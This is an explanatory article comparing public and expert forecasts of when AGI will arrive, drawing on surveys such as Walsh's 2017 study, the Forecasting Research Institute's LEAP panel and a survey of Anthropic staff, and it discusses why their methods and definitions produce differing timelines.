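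| Public First, UK | March 2023 | 2,003 UK adults | AI "as smart as a human" | Median 2030–2039; 21% "already" |
| AIMS supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, undefined | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years, without "never" |
| Public First, US | 2024 | US adults | AI "as smart as a human" | 55% by the end of the 2030s, including 28% "already" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | June–October 2024 | 1,026 Swedish adults | Machines able to do every job | 13% within 10 years; 72% "never" |
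| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Expert-level and superhuman AI, defined | 49% within 2 years and 49% within 5 years |

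## Does the public expect AGI sooner than experts do?

The public tends to give earlier dates for AGI than experts do when the two groups' dates come from different surveys. But in the most recent studies that asked both groups the same questions, the public usually expected slower progress.

### Separate surveys

In late 2023, the Sentience Institute compared the AIMS medians with forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. That December, Metaculus users expected AGI in August 2032. The AIMS median of two years, counted from mid-2023, gives a date about seven years earlier.

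The gap depends heavily on the choice of Metaculus question. One forecast put "weakly general" AI in March 2026, less than a year after the public's date for AGI. Users also gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but a machine could meet that standard by passing a conversation test with three human judges. The Institute points out that if people ran 50 such tests, one set of judges might happen to be easily persuaded. It also says Metaculus users' incentive to be accurate is unclear.

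The Institute also cited a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without disruption. The 2047 date is 22 years later than the AIMS median for AGI implies.

But the researchers' date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Yet the researchers' two dates are 69 years apart, about three times the gap between their 2047 date and the public's AGI date. The public therefore appears to expect AGI either two or nine decades sooner than AI researchers do, depending on which question from the researchers' survey an analyst uses.

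The expert date also depends on statistical choices. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, and tests several ways of combining individual forecasts into one curve. Using the median of the researchers' forecasts changed the curve a lot, but the author had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

### Walsh's 2017 study

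In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) avoided the problem of mismatched definitions by asking experts and non-experts the same question. He surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. Walsh defined HLMI as a computer that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents chose the dates by which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

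| Probability of HLMI | Readers | AI experts | Robotics experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

The readers' median date for a 50% chance was more than two decades earlier than either expert group's. The experts' 90% dates are less reliable because the list of years ended at 2100, so anyone who expected a later date could only choose "after 2100" or "never".

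Walsh concluded that HLMI might take several decades longer than "the public expects", but the readers were not a sample of the public. They had chosen to follow a link in an article about an AI program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed how many jobs machines might automate. These readers were probably more interested in AI than most people, and they had just read about one of its successes. About 85% of the site's readers had a degree, and only 29% lived in the United States.

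The choice of experts also mattered. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same definition in a survey of 170 people working in AI. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 2040, almost the same as the date Walsh's readers gave. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and tended to give earlier dates than the rest. Walsh suspected that researchers outside this specialty would be more cautious, so he recruited from outside it.

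### LEAP

The most extensive comparison now comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey. The panel began with about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

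The public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier research, so it is not a typical poll sample. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for their enjoyment of forecasting or their practice at it.

In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' on 71% of comparable questions and more on 21%. The two were statistically indistinguishable on 9%. For example, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. But individual answers overlapped a great deal. The chance that a randomly chosen expert had forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public was only 16% higher than in a coin toss.

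Many of these questions were about the use of AI, such as its share of working hours or the number of rides in driverless cars. Someone could expect AGI soon and still expect companies to adopt it slowly. The 71% figure therefore shows that the public expects slower progress in general, but doesn't by itself show that people expect AGI later.

Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, had questions more closely related to AGI, including some about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. These used a benchmark from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The table below combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* with one result from Wave 4, which ran in late 2025. All figures are medians.

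| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Year most panelists agree AGI exists, if before 2100 | Not in the summary | 2050 | 2047 |

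The three groups nearly agreed on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, but the public expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks seven years later than experts did. All three groups' near-term forecasts were too cautious, or nearly so. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model could already manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The companies question, from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is an exception. The public's date was one year earlier than the experts' and two years earlier than the superforecasters'. The differences are small, and the answer depends on stock prices and company structure as well as on AI.

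### LEAP's AGI question

For Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This definition is far more demanding than the Public First respondents' test of holding a conversation. A footnote in the institute's summary describes an even stricter standard, in which AI outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks.

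Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, assuming it happens, a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' probability was also 80%.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree by 2100, leaving out the 20% chance that it won't. Accounting for that, the experts' medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

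The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, though a public median would be the most direct way to compare the public's expectations with those of experts. The eight-hour result suggests that the public's date would be later than the experts', but software tasks are only one part of what AGI would have to do.

### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

One of LEAP's first questions drew criticism because it also relied on the panel's future opinion. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

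*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster predicts that a presidential candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of victory might be 80% or 90%. The post also describes a hypothetical question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. A forecaster who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption should answer about 100%, because nearly all volcanologists will know whether it happened.

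An author of the LEAP report at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but agreed that the report should say "best matching". After the blogger titotal also raised the error with the institute, it changed the report in December 2025. The revised text says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The post's other complaint was that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, for example, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The list had no option for stagnation, which may have pushed answers towards faster progress. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. To measure the effect, the institute would need to give another group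 a different set of scenarios.

The Wave 8 question about AGI avoids the vote-share error because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree. But it still adds the time needed for agreement to the time needed for the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2040.

Neither problem explains why the public forecast slower progress. Both groups answered the same questions, and the LEAP author says the vast majority of the panel's questions are conventional forecasts with easily checked outcomes.

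### Anthropic's staff and the public

The difference is larger between the public and people who build AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the research took place. It found that 39% of US adults and 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of those staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

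The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll that month. Respondents judged when AI would match a skilled expert at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, according to Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI for it. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and differed mainly about the future.

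The staff's answers were unweighted, and they may not represent all AI experts or even everyone at Anthropic. People who expect AI to advance quickly may be more likely to join an AI company, and employees may absorb their colleagues' expectations. Sacher and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the staff have had a different experience of what AI can do. The study can't separate these possibilities.

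Another difference is that the public could answer "don't know", while staff had no such option but could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure rose to 44%, still less than half the staff's.

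### Which experts?

Expert opinion varies widely, and Anthropic's staff are at the early end. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has an even earlier forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

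These forecasts had changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish member of the group gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly due to AI. By contrast, the median LEAP expert in the spring gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it would arrive before 2100.

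LEAP found little sign that experts' professions explain their disagreements. Its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of its original industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP could miss a difference between those companies and everyone else.

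Experts' predicted dates are also an uncertain standard for judging the public's. In Wave 4, the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

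### Why the comparisons disagree

The most obvious explanation for the public's early AGI dates is that AIMS respondents saw only a label, while many experts answered questions with demanding definitions. The survey of AI researchers shows that wording can move expert dates by decades, but the evidence that definitions have the same effect on the public is much weaker. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did not give lower probabilities for a more demanding definition. After reading a detailed definition, about half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents still expected expert-level AI within two years. A pollster could test the effect by giving a definition to a random half of a sample and only the label to the rest, but none of the public surveys described here did so.

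People may also expect AGI sooner than the particular abilities it would need, as the contrast between the Future of Life Institute's poll and YouGov's task questions suggested. This would fit the early dates in AIMS and the later ones in LEAP, whose questions are often about a specific task or benchmark. It remains a conjecture until someone asks the same respondents about both AGI and those abilities.

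Another possible cause is the belief that AGI already exists. In the Public First polls, 28% of Americans said that human-level AI already exists. If 28% of a sample counts as zero years, the overall median is at about the 31st percentile of the remaining answers, so it can be early even if most of the remaining respondents expect a long wait. LEAP's question leaves little room for this belief because it asks when a panel will agree that AGI exists. In Anthropic's survey, though, the public and staff broadly agreed about current abilities, which is some evidence that the public doesn't simply overrate today's AI.

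The AIMS medians also leave out "never" answers, but experts' dates can have the same problem. LEAP's 2050 date excludes the possibility that the panel won't recognise AGI this century, and including it adds seven or eight years. In a 2016 survey of 80 fellows of a leading AI association, cited by Walsh, a quarter said superintelligence would never arrive. Anyone with the AIMS data could calculate how much leaving out "never" answers changes the medians. The exclusion can't explain LEAP's result for eight-hour tasks, where the public expected slower progress than experts did.

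Differences between samples probably affect these comparisons too, though nobody has measured by how much. The AIMS comparison of Ipsos and Prolific didn't cover AGI dates. Walsh's readers volunteered after reading about an AI victory, while many of LEAP's public respondents were experienced survey participants. Either group's forecasts could be earlier or later than those of the country as a whole.

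Walsh's study and LEAP may differ partly because they were conducted years apart. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the average estimate of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.39 points among LEAP's superforecasters, 0.20 among its experts and 0.07 among the public. If expert timelines have also shortened faster than the public's since 2017, experts could have come to expect AGI sooner than the public does without the public becoming more sceptical. However, the impact scale doesn't measure when people expect AGI to arrive, and Walsh's volunteers were too unusual to represent the public in 2017.
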